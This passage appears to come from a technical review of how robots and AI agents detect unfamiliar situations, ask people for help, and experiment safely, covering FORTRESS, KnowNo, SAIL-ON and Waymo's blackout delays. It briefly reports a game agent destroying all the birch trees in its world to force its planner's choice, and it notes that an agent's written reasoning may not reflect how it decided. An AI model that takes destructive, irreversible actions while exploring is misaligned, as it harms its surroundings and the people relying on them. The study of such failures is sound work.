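FORTRESS, the system presented in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), does most of its slow reasoning before the detector raises an alarm. While the drone is flying normally, a vision-language model looks for possible landing places, and FORTRESS stores their positions. Another model lists general ways things could go wrong in the area, such as being near a person or high temperatures.

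FORTRESS converts each of these failure modes into an embedding and measures how close descriptions of safe scenes come to it. It treats a place as dangerous if its description comes closer to a failure mode than nearly all the safe ones do. For example, a person and a ladder may each be safe, but the description "a person on a ladder" comes close to "worker injury". After an alarm, the drone plans a route around the dangerous areas to a stored landing place.

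| Step | When | Average time on the drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find landing places | Before the alarm | 5.8 seconds |
| List failure modes | Before the alarm | 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the model |
| Set the thresholds | Before the alarm | 3.9 to 5.4 seconds |
| Check for danger | After the alarm | 0.01 seconds |
| Plan a route | After the alarm | 1.3 seconds |

In simulation, FORTRESS found safe routes more often than a version of AESOP's planner that did not try to avoid such hazards on the way to the fallback. However, a car travelling at 10 metres per second would cover 13 metres while the planner computed a route.

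Ganai and colleagues tested the danger check on invented scenes for boats and cars, and on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. They scored it by averaging its accuracy on dangerous scenes with its accuracy on safe ones. With the best embedding model for each setting, it scored 97% for boats, 90% for cars and 90% for the robot. Asking a reasoning model about each scene on the spot gave at most 83%, 86% and 87%, respectively.

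But the best embedding model was different in each setting. The one that scored 97% on boats scored 73% on the walking robot's data, and the best one for the walking robot scored 72% on boats. The reasoning model o3-mini never scored below 83%. Engineers who do not know which embedding model suits a new setting might therefore do better with the slower reasoning model, if the robot has time for it.

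FORTRESS also relies on people to write general descriptions of the fallbacks, such as "empty flat roofs". Its stored destinations do not move, and it stays outside a fixed radius around each hazard, so it cannot yet plan manoeuvres such as merging into a gap in moving traffic.

### When the slower reasoner is a person

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) propose a similar arrangement for software agents in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*. They call a yes-or-no novelty signal "insufficient on its own" because an agent may adapt successfully to something new. Their framework has one detector for each stream of data the agent receives. An alarm activates a second layer that shows how the agent is handling the input, and a human operator then decides whether to let the agent continue, interrupt it or start a fallback.

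The paper's example is an agent that watches for leaks while a ship takes on liquid hydrogen. The detector flags an unfamiliar pressure reading. The operator lets the agent continue because its written reasoning shows that it has recognised a possible leak and taken a cautious step.

The framework's weak point is the model's written reasoning, which Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The driving monitor that Elhafsi and colleagues built gave reasonable-sounding explanations for opposite verdicts on the same objects, so an operator could easily approve a mistake. The framework is also too slow for real-time decisions, and nobody has tested it yet.

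### Correcting the observation or the action

A robot trained by imitation may fail with a pencil even though it has already learned every movement the task requires. Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy (2025), in *Adapting by Analogy*, solve this by changing the input to the robot's controller. When the robot's observations are unlike those in its training, it asks an expert which familiar object the new one works like. The expert might tell it to match pencils with pens.

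The robot then searches its training recordings for moments when its arm was in a similar position and a pen was roughly where the pencil is now. It averages the embeddings of the best matches and gives the controller this average in place of the current observation, so the controller acts as if the pencil were a pen.

If the matching recordings would lead to different movements, the robot asks the expert to be more specific. When sorting rubbish, for example, it can pick up an item before the expert says whether it is food waste or recycling, but it needs that answer before putting the item down.

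Gupta and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm with two tasks, sweeping rubbish to the correct side and dropping an object into a mug. The method raised the success rate with new objects, including tortilla chips, a battery and a wooden block, by about 76 percentage points on both tasks. Two versions that used computed similarity instead of an expert to choose matches succeeded in about a third of the sweeping runs and none of the mug runs. Similar appearance was a poor guide for sweeping because the correct side depended on what the rubbish was made of.

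The robot often needed the expert's help, asking an average of 5.2 times per run with the tortilla chips and 3.8 times even with crumpled paper, which was in its training data. The method also works only if a movement the robot already knows suits the new object. Because the controller no longer receives the current image, it could miss anything absent from the matched recordings, such as a hand reaching for the mug.

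*Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, GLOVES, that corrects the robot's actions instead. GLOVES uses a flow model, a network that gradually turns random noise into something resembling its training examples. Its training examples are short sequences of expert actions, each paired with a camera image. Running the model backwards turns a proposed sequence into noise, and the size of that noise is the sequence's score, s. A high score suggests that an expert would not have acted that way.

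GLOVES compares this score with the scores of n held-out expert sequences:

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

This is a conformal test. In the main detection experiments, a sequence failed it if p was 0.005 or less. With 999 held-out sequences, that means at most four scored as high as the proposal. With fewer than 199, no proposal could fail, because even the strangest would have a p above 0.005.

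If a sequence fails, GLOVES moves it closer to what an expert might do. It keeps the sequence close to the original proposal to preserve the intention, because the flow model has no information about the robot's goal. One method adds some noise to the proposal and uses the flow model to remove it. Another trains a second flow model on the robot's own actions and calculates the correction from the difference between the two models.

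With the test in use, GLOVES raised one robot model's success rate from 46.7% to 62.0% at entering codes on a simulated keypad, and from 26.3% to 44.7% at placing cans. A real robot arm plugging in a charger went from succeeding in 18 of 40 attempts to succeeding in all 40, but Sun and colleagues list that result for GLOVES without the test.

The correction seems to account for most of the improvement. In experiments with deliberately faulty actions, correcting only the sequences that the test flagged, rather than every sequence, changed average success by between −1.7 and +3.9 percentage points. The test's main benefits are that it leaves good actions alone and can save computing time. It caught 76% of the faulty sequences and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the good ones. It caught only 34% of the cases in which the robot repeated its previous sequence, although repeating a sequence is sometimes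 harmless.

A new object may need a movement that no expert demonstrated. The test could then flag the right movement as unfamiliar, and the correction would pull it towards a familiar one. GLOVES is therefore better suited to correcting clumsy execution of a known task than to handling a task that has changed.

### When new cases do not resemble the calibration data

A calibrated threshold keeps its intended false-alarm rate only if new familiar cases come from the same source as the held-out cases used to set it. One version of AESOP's fast detector compared camera images directly, using the vision-language model CLIP, and raised false alarms on 5% of ordinary driving scenes. Its records included ordinary images from the same routes on which the strange objects appeared. When Sinha and colleagues left those routes out of the records, the false-alarm rate rose to 57%, because the detector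 also flagged ordinary streets it had not seen before.

Comparing written descriptions avoided this problem because a description leaves out most of a street's appearance. More records also help, but in Sinha and colleagues' tests, the variety of ordinary things in the records mattered more than the number of records.

A threshold can also give the intended false-alarm rate on average but miss it on every trip. Sinha and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that a car usually meets one kind of weather on a trip, while its training data mix many kinds. Suppose one trip in ten is in snow, and the detector raises false alarms on half of the scenes in snow and on none in other weather. The overall rate is 5%, but the rate on any one trip is either 0% or 50%.

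UNISafe reduces this problem by calibrating on whole recordings instead of single moments. For each held-out recording, it finds a level that the uncertainty rarely exceeds. It then sets a single ε high enough to exceed this level for most recordings. The guarantee applies to a new run as a whole, but still only if the run is like the earlier ones.

Several thresholds used together can also produce more false alarms than any one of them alone. FORTRESS has a threshold for each failure mode. If it had ten, and each wrongly flagged 2% of safe places, together they could flag up to 20%.

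Huriot and colleagues adjust the threshold while the robot is working. Their filter predicts how safe the next state will be and compares the prediction with a new estimate once the robot gets there. If its predictions have been too optimistic, it demands a larger safety margin before letting the robot's ordinary controller act. The size of the margin depends on a number αₜ, which changes at each step:

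αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the error rate the designers will accept, λ is the speed of adjustment, and errₜ is 1 if the new estimate was below the range the filter allowed for and 0 otherwise. A lower αₜ means a larger margin. With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.05, each error lowers αₜ by 0.04 and each step without an error raises it by 0.01. Four steps without an error therefore cancel one error, which keeps the long-run error rate at about one in five.

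This works even when conditions change, because it does not require exchangeable data. But the guarantee applies only to the long-run average. If αₜ also starts at 0.2, the error rate after T steps can differ from the target by up to 17/T. After 100 steps it could still be 37%, and it is guaranteed to be within one percentage point only after 1,700 steps.

In a simulation of a car driving to a series of goals among obstacles, the car spent 287 of 1,000 steps in unsafe states with its ordinary controller. A filter with a fixed threshold reduced this to 140, and the adaptive filter reduced it to 20 at its most cautious setting. The average number of goals reached fell from 5.9 with no filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the adaptive filter. States were classed as unsafe using the learned safety estimate, which can be wrong, and Huriot and colleagues do not report collisions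 for this test.

The adaptive filter also has to make some errors before it can correct for them. A robot that meets the same kind of disturbance many times can benefit from the filter, but a car that meets an unknown object once may have no earlier errors to learn from.

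## When should the agent ask a person, and when may it experiment?

An agent that meets an unfamiliar object only once has no mistakes of its own to learn from, but someone else may already know what to do. Liu and colleagues list four options for an agent with no response ready: ask a person, copy another agent, try an action and observe the result, or transfer a response from a similar case.

Copying needs another agent nearby, and transfer needs a similar enough case. *Cognitive Agentic AI* (Ghamati, Amirabdollahian and colleagues) describes a humanoid robot that comments on what a person is doing, such as drinking or climbing stairs. It turns the camera image into keywords and compares them with the keywords for 14 activities it knows. If the similarity is above 90%, the robot responds as usual. Between 60% and 89%, it adapts what it learned from the most similar activities. It detected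 new tasks with 89% accuracy and adapted to them with 80% accuracy.

The similarity can be misleading. In the keyword list for drinking, "stairs" appears 1,200 times and "cup" only 600, so a good match may partly reflect the building. This error matters little when the worst outcome is an odd remark. When the similarity is below 60%, the robot should explore, but Ghamati and colleagues leave exploration to future work. An agent with no similar case and nobody to copy has to ask or experiment.

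### What an answer is worth

Outside the school, the car with an unknown object in its lane assigned a probability of 0.5 to a bag, 0.3 to a block and 0.2 to a child. Its best action was to brake hard, with a loss of 10. If the car could identify the object first, it would continue for a bag (loss 0), pass slowly for a block (2) and brake for a child (10). Its expected loss would then be 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.6. An answer would therefore reduce the expected loss by at most 7.4, and the car should ask only if the loss from the delay and the interruption is smaller than that.

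In general, the most an answer can be worth is

V = min EL(a) − Σ p(o) × min L(a, o)

where both minimums are over the available actions. Decision theorists call V the expected value of perfect information. It equals the expected regret of the best action the agent can choose without asking. Braking hard has regrets of 10, 8 and 0 for the three objects, and 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 is again 7.4. *Act or Clarify?* (2026), which models how people choose between acting and asking, traces the idea to a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer. It proposes that uncertainty matters most when mistakes are costly.

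The other two places in the lane example show why uncertainty is a poor guide by itself:

| Place | Expected loss without asking | Expected loss if the car knew the object | Value of knowing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landfill | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Lorry | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| School | 10 | 2.6 | 7.4 |

The car is less sure what the object is when it lies behind the lorry than when it lies beside the landfill. But a person's answer would help less behind the lorry, because passing slowly is nearly the best action there whether the object is a bag or a block.

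A narrower question can be almost as useful as a full identification. If the car outside the school asks only whether the object is a child, it brakes after a yes and passes slowly after a no. Its expected loss falls to 3.1, so the answer is worth 6.9. Asking whether the object is a block is worth only 2.4, because the car still has to brake after a no. *Value of Information* (2026) gives software assistants a procedure for choosing questions. The assistant estimates the value of each possible question, subtracts a fixed penalty per question and asks the one with the highest positive result. If no result is positive, it stops asking and acts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has a similar rule, in which the penalty can depend on the length of the messages. With a budget of 50 words for the user, a 75-word reply has a penalty of 0.5 and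 a 100-word reply has a penalty of 1.

A question has value as information only if its answer could change something. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) counts permission as one of those things. An assistant may be certain which payment to make and still need its user's approval.

People also make mistakes. If the helper outside the school fails to recognise one child in 20 but never mistakes anything else for a child, the yes-or-no answer is worth 6.0 instead of 6.9. An answer can also be correct without telling the agent what to do. In Liu and colleagues' example, a car asks its passenger about a black patch on the road and learns that it is tar. If the car has no information about tar, the name doesn't help, and the car has to ask what to do.

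The person's answer must also arrive in time. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, 40 metres from the object, needs about 7 metres to stop, so it has about 3.3 seconds before it must brake. If it stops first and asks afterwards, it has already incurred most of the loss that the answer could have prevented, and the answer can only help it decide when to move again.

### Asking when more than one option remains

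*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot following spoken or written instructions should ask for help. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has both a plastic bowl and a metal one on it.

A language model first proposes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. To decide which options are plausible enough to keep, the researchers use 400 example scenarios in which they have marked the right option. The score of each scenario is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. If the robot should succeed in 85% of cases, the cut-off is the score in position ⌈0.85 × 401⌉ = 341, counting from the smallest. (Ren and colleagues make the level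 slightly stricter, so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the example sets they might have drawn.)

If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3, both remain and the robot asks which one to use. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot uses it without asking.

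KnowNo guarantees the chosen success rate if new scenarios come from the same source as the examples and the person answers correctly. The text given to the language model must also describe the objects properly, and the robot must be able to carry out the step it chooses. Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on an arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen:

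| | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toy food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% of runs |
| Toy food, no help | none | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of runs |
| Kitchen, no help | none | 62% | 51% | never |

The plans met their targets in both tests. In the kitchen, the robot sometimes planned a task correctly but failed to carry it out, and it needed a lot of help. KnowNo makes up for a poor model by asking more often. When the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured certain answer letters, the share of correct plans stayed at 87% but the share of runs with a question rose to 86%.

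The guarantee is weakest for new kinds of object, because they are unlikely to resemble the examples. If the model is confidently wrong about such an object, only one option remains and the robot does not ask. The "something not listed" option helps only if the model gives it enough probability.

KnowNo also treats every failure as equally bad. Suppose a robot is 95% sure that a bowl is safe to heat, heating an unsafe bowl has a loss of 1,000, and asking a question has a loss of 5. Going ahead has an expected loss of 50, so the robot should ask, but under KnowNo with a cut-off of 0.2 it would not. *Value of Information* criticises earlier methods for ignoring such differences in stakes.

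Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. Their robot generates several possible movements and uses a world model to predict the result of each. A vision-language model describes the predicted results in words, and a conformal test keeps those that could match the instruction, along with "none of the above" if plausible.

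If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person a question, such as whether they wanted the block on the left or the right. If only "none of the above" remains, a person has to take over and demonstrate what to do, and the robot learns a correction to its controller. The robot thus distinguishes between asking what the person wants, which takes them little effort, and asking them to teach a skill it lacks, which takes much more. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that did not calibrate the model's confidence.

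Long tasks are harder, because one doubtful movement can affect everything after it. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a separate network to track a robot model's uncertainty over time and predict when the robot needs help. This worked best when people had labelled the training data in detail, and conformal prediction served mainly as a baseline. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) still uses a threshold on uncertainty, but sets it by running whole tasks and counting the failures instead of checking each action separately.

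### Asking to avoid a catastrophe

If a mistake is irreversible, an agent needs a low total risk over its working life, and a low risk at each step may not be enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor at any step to show what the mentor would do. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances at each step, and the agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's.

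Their first theorem is that, in the worst case, the agent's regret approaches 1 if the share of steps on which it asks the mentor falls to zero. This means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

The proof combines many small risks. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two possible actions. The range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent predict the safe action in another. Each wrong action has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If the agent acts a million times and asks 1,000 questions, it must guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of avoiding any catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

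The second theorem gives conditions under which the agent's regret and its rate of asking both fall to zero over time. It adds the assumption that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough for an ordinary learning algorithm to learn when mistakes are not catastrophic. It also needs local generalisation, which lets the agent reuse the mentor's actions in similar situations.

The agent in this proof runs a standard learning algorithm that proposes an action. It then finds the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that same action. If even that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor, which is its only response to novelty. Like UNISafe, it considers the action as well as the situation, so the same situation can count as familiar when the proposed action is to slow down but unfamiliar when it is to drive on.

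The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the limit on questions over T steps grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and the limit on regret falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limits for a million steps are about 100,000 questions and a regret of 0.01 when n = 1, and about 720,000 questions and a regret of 0.52 when n = 10. A camera image contains far more than ten numbers, although a good summary of it might not.

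Plaut, Zhu and Russell ended by asking whether an agent could also earn a high reward in a world where some actions permanently change what is possible later. Plaut and colleagues later proved that it can, under similar assumptions, in the paper with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the agent asks the mentor less and less often.

Both papers assume a mentor who answers immediately, however many questions the agent asks. The mentor need not be perfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better not to use AI in applications where no mentor acts safely almost all the time.

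### When a whole fleet asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes how the company's driverless taxis coped. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that they have made the safest choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that requests backed up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the traffic jams.

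Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Each request may have been reasonable by itself, but one event led many cars to send requests at once, and the number of people available to answer did not grow to match.

A rough calculation shows how requests for help can overwhelm the people answering them. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and its helpers can answer 40 requests a minute. If each moving car asks once every 50 minutes, 20 requests arrive each minute, which the helpers can easily handle. In a blackout, each moving car might ask every 5 minutes. The queue would then grow until only 200 cars were still moving, because those 200 would produce 40 requests a minute. The other 800 would be waiting, for 20 minutes each. If each moving car asked only every 25 minutes, all 1,000 could keep moving with hardly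 any wait.

In these conditions, the earlier rule for asking must also count the harm from delaying everyone else in the queue, which increases as the queue grows. An answer worth 7.4 to one car is not worth requesting if the delay does 20 worth of harm to the others.

The cars' questions were also closely related, because once someone has confirmed that the power is out in a district, the same answer applies at many junctions. Waymo's remedy is to send information about a power cut to the whole fleet so that the cars can cross dark junctions more decisively. During the blackout, the company also paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

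In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, notes that some of the stranded taxis were blocking others. The helpers may then have to free one car before another can move, which is hard to arrange if the system treats each car as independent. Smith speculates that poor handling of the queue may have made the delays worse than the shortage of helpers alone would have. He also argues that a car that stops in a traffic lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, may belong at level 3 of the SAE scale rather than level 4.

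Software agents have the same problem on a smaller scale. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents that need answers from the same person at the same time. One is building a sales report and asks which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout and asks whether customers can combine two discounts. In the paper's mathematical model, each agent can ask the person, search old records for the answer, or do work that doesn't depend on it.

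There is a proof that no rule that considers each agent separately is always best. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits. Which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions in the queue. Wang and colleagues propose a policy that calculates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each, the policy's average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible and 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask.

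The model assumes that the person's answers are always right and that the chances of finding an answer in the records are known. It also lets an agent withdraw its question if it finds the answer first, as a driverless car could if the lights came back on.

### Experimenting after a plan fails

If nobody can answer, the agent may have to find out for itself. The agent that Goel and colleagues built for the Minecraft-like world has a set of recovery steps, which depend on what went wrong:

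| What went wrong | What the agent does |
| --- | --- |
| It cannot find any plan | Explores rooms, objects and other actors it has not examined, then plans again |
| A condition for an action no longer holds | Corrects its knowledge and plans again |
| An action has only some of the expected effects | Corrects its description of the action and plans again |
| An action has none of the expected effects | Works through a series of experiments |

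Suppose the agent can no longer break a tree into logs. It may first retry the action, in case the failure was a fluke, and then try again while holding a tool, because other materials need one. If that fails, it can try other actions on the same tree, or the same action on another kind of tree. These experiments are quick because they use what the agent already knows about similar objects and actions, but they cover only a small share of the possibilities.

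If they all fail, the agent turns to reinforcement learning. It tries sequences of actions and receives a reward when it has achieved what the failed action should have achieved and can plan the rest of the task from there. It focuses on actions that involve the novelty, which is faster than trying everything.

Goel and colleagues tested this learner on four changes to the world. They ran 50 attempts at the task for each change, with up to 600 steps per attempt, and averaged the results over ten runs:

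| Change | What it tests | Success without the learner | Success with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "This is just random" | Actions with unpredictable results | 2% | 21% |
| "Convince me" | A change the agent can benefit from | 0% | 59% |
| "Sapling can't grow here!" | The importance of location | 5% | 10% |
| "Show me your card first" | A required sequence of actions | 0% | 21% |

The learner helped in all four cases, but the researchers had designed the changes so that no other part of the agent could handle them. The results show that trial and error can solve problems the other steps can't, but not how often such problems occur. The success rates include attempts made while the agent was still learning, so it may have done better by the end. It did poorly with the sapling because it could choose only high-level actions, not individual movements.

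### Why a road is different

Trial and error works in a simulator because a failed attempt has almost no consequences and the agent can start afresh. Each run in this test allowed up to 30,000 steps. Liu and colleagues describe the same approach as extremely challenging in the real world, where actions have consequences that the agent cannot reverse.

The lane example shows how much loss the experiments would add. Outside the school, the expected losses were 215 for continuing, 21.1 for passing slowly and 10 for braking hard. Goel and colleagues' learner starts with an exploration rate of 30%. A car that chose one of the three actions at random in 30% of such encounters, and braked hard in the rest, would lose an average of 21.6 more per encounter than one that always braked hard, mostly because it would sometimes drive into children.

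Even in a game, the agent can damage its surroundings while it learns. In one version, a new kind of birch tree gave no rubber, but the planner kept choosing birches. The learner solved this by breaking all the birches, which left the planner with only the oaks. That worked because the agent didn't need the birches for anything else. Goel and colleagues warn that if actions are irreversible and the world doesn't restart, the learner may destroy every way to complete the task.

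### What makes an experiment acceptable

An agent can still experiment in the real world if the consequences are limited. A reasonable experiment, or probe, is one that the agent can reverse, that has small effects even if the agent is badly wrong about the object, and that the agent or a person watches and can stop at once.

A cardboard box full of concrete can look empty to a camera, but a warehouse robot can test it with a gentle push. If friction is 0.4 times the weight, an empty box of 1 kilogram slides at a push of about 4 newtons, while a box of 60 kilograms needs about 235. A robot that limits its push to 10 newtons will move the empty box but not the heavy one. The robot learns something useful from either result, and it can keep to the limit without knowing what is in the box.

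The limit on experiments should depend on the action, because the agent can't rely on its description of the object. A push of 10 newtons is harmless to nearly all boxes, but not to a full glass near the edge of a table. The agent should therefore look from another angle first, without touching the object, and push only if it still needs to know more.

A probe, like a question, is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected loss by more than it adds. Suppose the car outside the school can sound its horn, which adds a loss of 0.5, and a child would visibly react 90% of the time, while a bag or a block never would. The car brakes hard if it sees a reaction and passes slowly otherwise. Its expected loss falls from 10 to 4.9, or 5.4 including the horn. However, a child is still there in about 2.4% of the cases without a reaction, so a designer who wants a lower risk would have the car brake even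 when it sees no reaction. The horn might also startle a child into running.

Software agents often have safer ways to experiment. An assistant that doesn't know what a command does can run it on a copy of the files and discard the copy afterwards. This works only if the command can't reach anything outside the copy, because discarding the copy won't undo outside effects such as a sent email.

Robots can run some of their first experiments in a world model. Yuan and colleagues' robot predicts the results of several movements before choosing one, and asks a person to step in when none of them looks right. A bad outcome in a prediction does no harm, but the prediction may be as wrong as the one in which a simulated car jumped to safety. Predictions can help a robot rule out bad ideas, but it may still need to try a small experiment on a new object.

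Physical probing also conflicts with safety filters such as UNISafe. These filters keep a robot out of states whose outcomes it can't predict, but the most informative experiments often have unpredictable results. The game-playing agent for ARC-AGI-3 deliberately chose such experiments, but its mistakes did little harm. A robot could prioritise actions in the same way after ruling out any that might cause serious or permanent harm.

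The agent also needs to know when to stop experimenting and ask. Wang and colleagues' formula for searching old records gives a useful comparison. Let p be the probability that the answer is there at all, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p at 0.8 and α at 0.5, the first search has a 40% chance of success. The chance falls to 33% after one failure, 25% after two and 17% after three, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer is not in the records. Repeated probes of the same kind follow a similar pattern if they can't detect the property that matters. Pushing a box many times will not reveal whether its contents are poisonous, so after a few uninformative pushes the robot should ask someone who might know.

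## What have tests of whole agents shown?

Most of the experiments described so far tested a single step, such as raising an alarm, naming a hazard or asking for help. A whole agent has to handle every step while completing a task, so it can do well at one step and still fail. From November 2019, DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded several years of work on testing whole agents through its SAIL-ON programme.

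### Keeping the novelties secret

DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines a novel situation as one that violates a stated or unstated assumption about the world, the agents in it or how they interact. Both new objects and new rules can do this. In one of DARPA's examples, sevens suddenly become wild during a poker game.

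DARPA complained that researchers usually tested their systems on novelties they had invented themselves, so it divided the work. Some teams wrote programs that altered a familiar game or task in ways that were hard to predict, other teams built the agents, and a government team checked the agents independently. In slides about their agent OpenMIND, Musliner, Pelican and colleagues credit four of the programme's other teams with making objective evaluation possible.

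An agent in these tests performs a series of tasks called a tournament. The first tasks are ordinary, but at a point the agent can't predict, a novelty appears and stays for the rest of the tournament. DARPA asked for separate measures of whether the agent identified the change and how well it responded.

If a novelty appears in task 11 of a 50-task tournament and the agent reports it in task 13, the tournament counts as a correct detection with a delay of two tasks. If the agent completes 30 of the last 40 tasks, its success rate is 75%. If it had reported a novelty in task 6, the tournament would count as a false alarm, even if the agent also noticed the real change later.

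Because the novelty persists in a tournament, an agent can fail several times, learn and still get a good average score. A car that meets an unknown object in its lane has only one attempt, so success in a tournament is weak evidence that an agent would handle that case well.

### The Polycraft evaluation

Goel and colleagues tested their agent this way in Polycraft, a version of Minecraft with the same pogo stick task and a rival that competes for the materials. The test covered 288 novelties, with three tournaments for each (864 in total). Each tournament had 50 tasks, and the novelty was present in the last 30 to 45. The developers knew 216 of the novelties while they were building the agent, and the other 72 were kept secret. The published averages combine the two groups.

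The evaluators sorted the novelties into ten categories. (These describe what changed in the world, unlike Goel and colleagues' four types, which describe the effect on a plan.) The basic version of the agent, which reasons with facts and rules and has no learned parts, got these results:

| Category | Example | Correctly detected | Task success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relations | Traders appear in different places | 96.3% | 48.4% |
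| Objects | A fence blocks the way to the trees | 95.9% | 82.9% |
| Actors | A thief steals from the agent | 92.3% | 52.6% |
| Environments | Wind alters the agent's movement | 92.2% | 41.1% |
| Attributes | A new kind of tree gives no rubber | 86.7% | 58.5% |
| Representations | The names of items are partly scrambled | 85.0% | 66.7% |
| Events | Trees rot and grow back | 77.3% | 48.8% |
| Goals | The rival looks for different materials | 70.0% | 81.2% |
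| Interactions | Traders are sometimes busy | 64.2% | 65.4% |
| Actions | The rival trades, and the traders do not | 61.1% | 94.4% |

The agent missed action novelties more often than any other kind, but it nearly always completed its task of making a pogo stick. It detected over 90% of environment novelties but completed fewer than half of the tasks that included them. Across the ten categories, the correlation between detection and success is about −0.54. Ten categories are too few to show that the true relationship is negative, and some kinds of change are harder to overcome than others.

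A fairer comparison is between detectors within the same category of novelty. Goel and colleagues added a neural network that learns how the other actors usually behave and reports unlikely actions. Detection of goal novelties rose from 70.0% to 95.6%, but success rose only from 81.2% to 82.7%. For action novelties, detection rose from 61.1% to 74.1%, and success from 94.4% to 94.6%. Better detection had almost no effect on success here, mainly because the agent was already succeeding without it.

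In one goal novelty, the rival starts to mine diamonds first, so an agent that leaves them until later finds none. The basic agent never notices the change, but its planner happens to mine diamonds early. The agent with the added network detects the rival's unusual behaviour and copies it to get the diamonds. Both agents do well, so they differ only on the measure of detection.

The opposite happens when the agent has to break its tree tap to get rubber. It discovers that collecting rubber no longer works, but its recovery procedure doesn't try other actions when the failed action involves two objects, here the tap and the tree, so it usually gives up. Occasionally the rival cuts down the tree, and the agent breaks the tap to move it elsewhere and finds that it has rubber.

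The agent achieved its high score for new objects in a game that gives it the names and positions of objects as text, so it doesn't have to recognise them from images. A new kind of object therefore appears as an unfamiliar word, which is far easier to detect than an unfamiliar shape.

### More detection, less success

Goel and colleagues compared five versions of the agent. The learner in this table is the trial-and-error component whose separate test appeared in the previous section:

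| Version | Correctly detected | False alarms | Task success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic agent | 83.3% | 3.2% | 64.4% |
| With behaviour network | 86.1% | 6.1% | 64.0% |
| With learner | 84.7% | 2.3% | 66.6% |
| With both | 88.7% | 1.6% | 61.9% |
| Vision only | 56.6% | 34.1% | not tested |

The version that detected the most novelties completed the fewest tasks. Goel and colleagues suggest that its two additions interfered with each other. The learner's experiments change the surroundings, which may make the other actors behave differently. The behaviour network then detects this as another novelty, and the agent spends even more time exploring.

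That explanation is plausible, but each version went through the tournaments only once, so the results don't show how much its score would vary between runs. The percentages are also less precise than the number of tasks suggests. Each version attempted about 32,000 tasks with a novelty, but these came from only 288 novelties, and an agent that can't handle a novelty is likely to fail at it repeatedly. The gaps of 0.4 and 2.2 percentage points between the basic agent and the versions with one addition are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

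The drop to 61.9% is slightly more credible, because the agent with both additions had a lower success rate than the basic agent in eight categories, the same rate in one and a higher rate in one. But a fault in that one run could also have lowered success in most categories together. Either way, detecting 5.4 percentage points more of the novelties brought no visible benefit.

Small false-alarm rates also add up over a tournament. In three tournaments with no novelty, the version with the behaviour network raised a false alarm in three of 150 tasks, or 2%, which spoiled two of the three tournaments. At that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 tasks is 64%.

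### Why a visual alarm could not guide the agent

The vision-only version cuts each image into small squares, and a network trained on ordinary scenes reconstructs them. Squares that it reconstructs badly are probably unfamiliar. The novelty score is the largest reconstruction error in the whole task.

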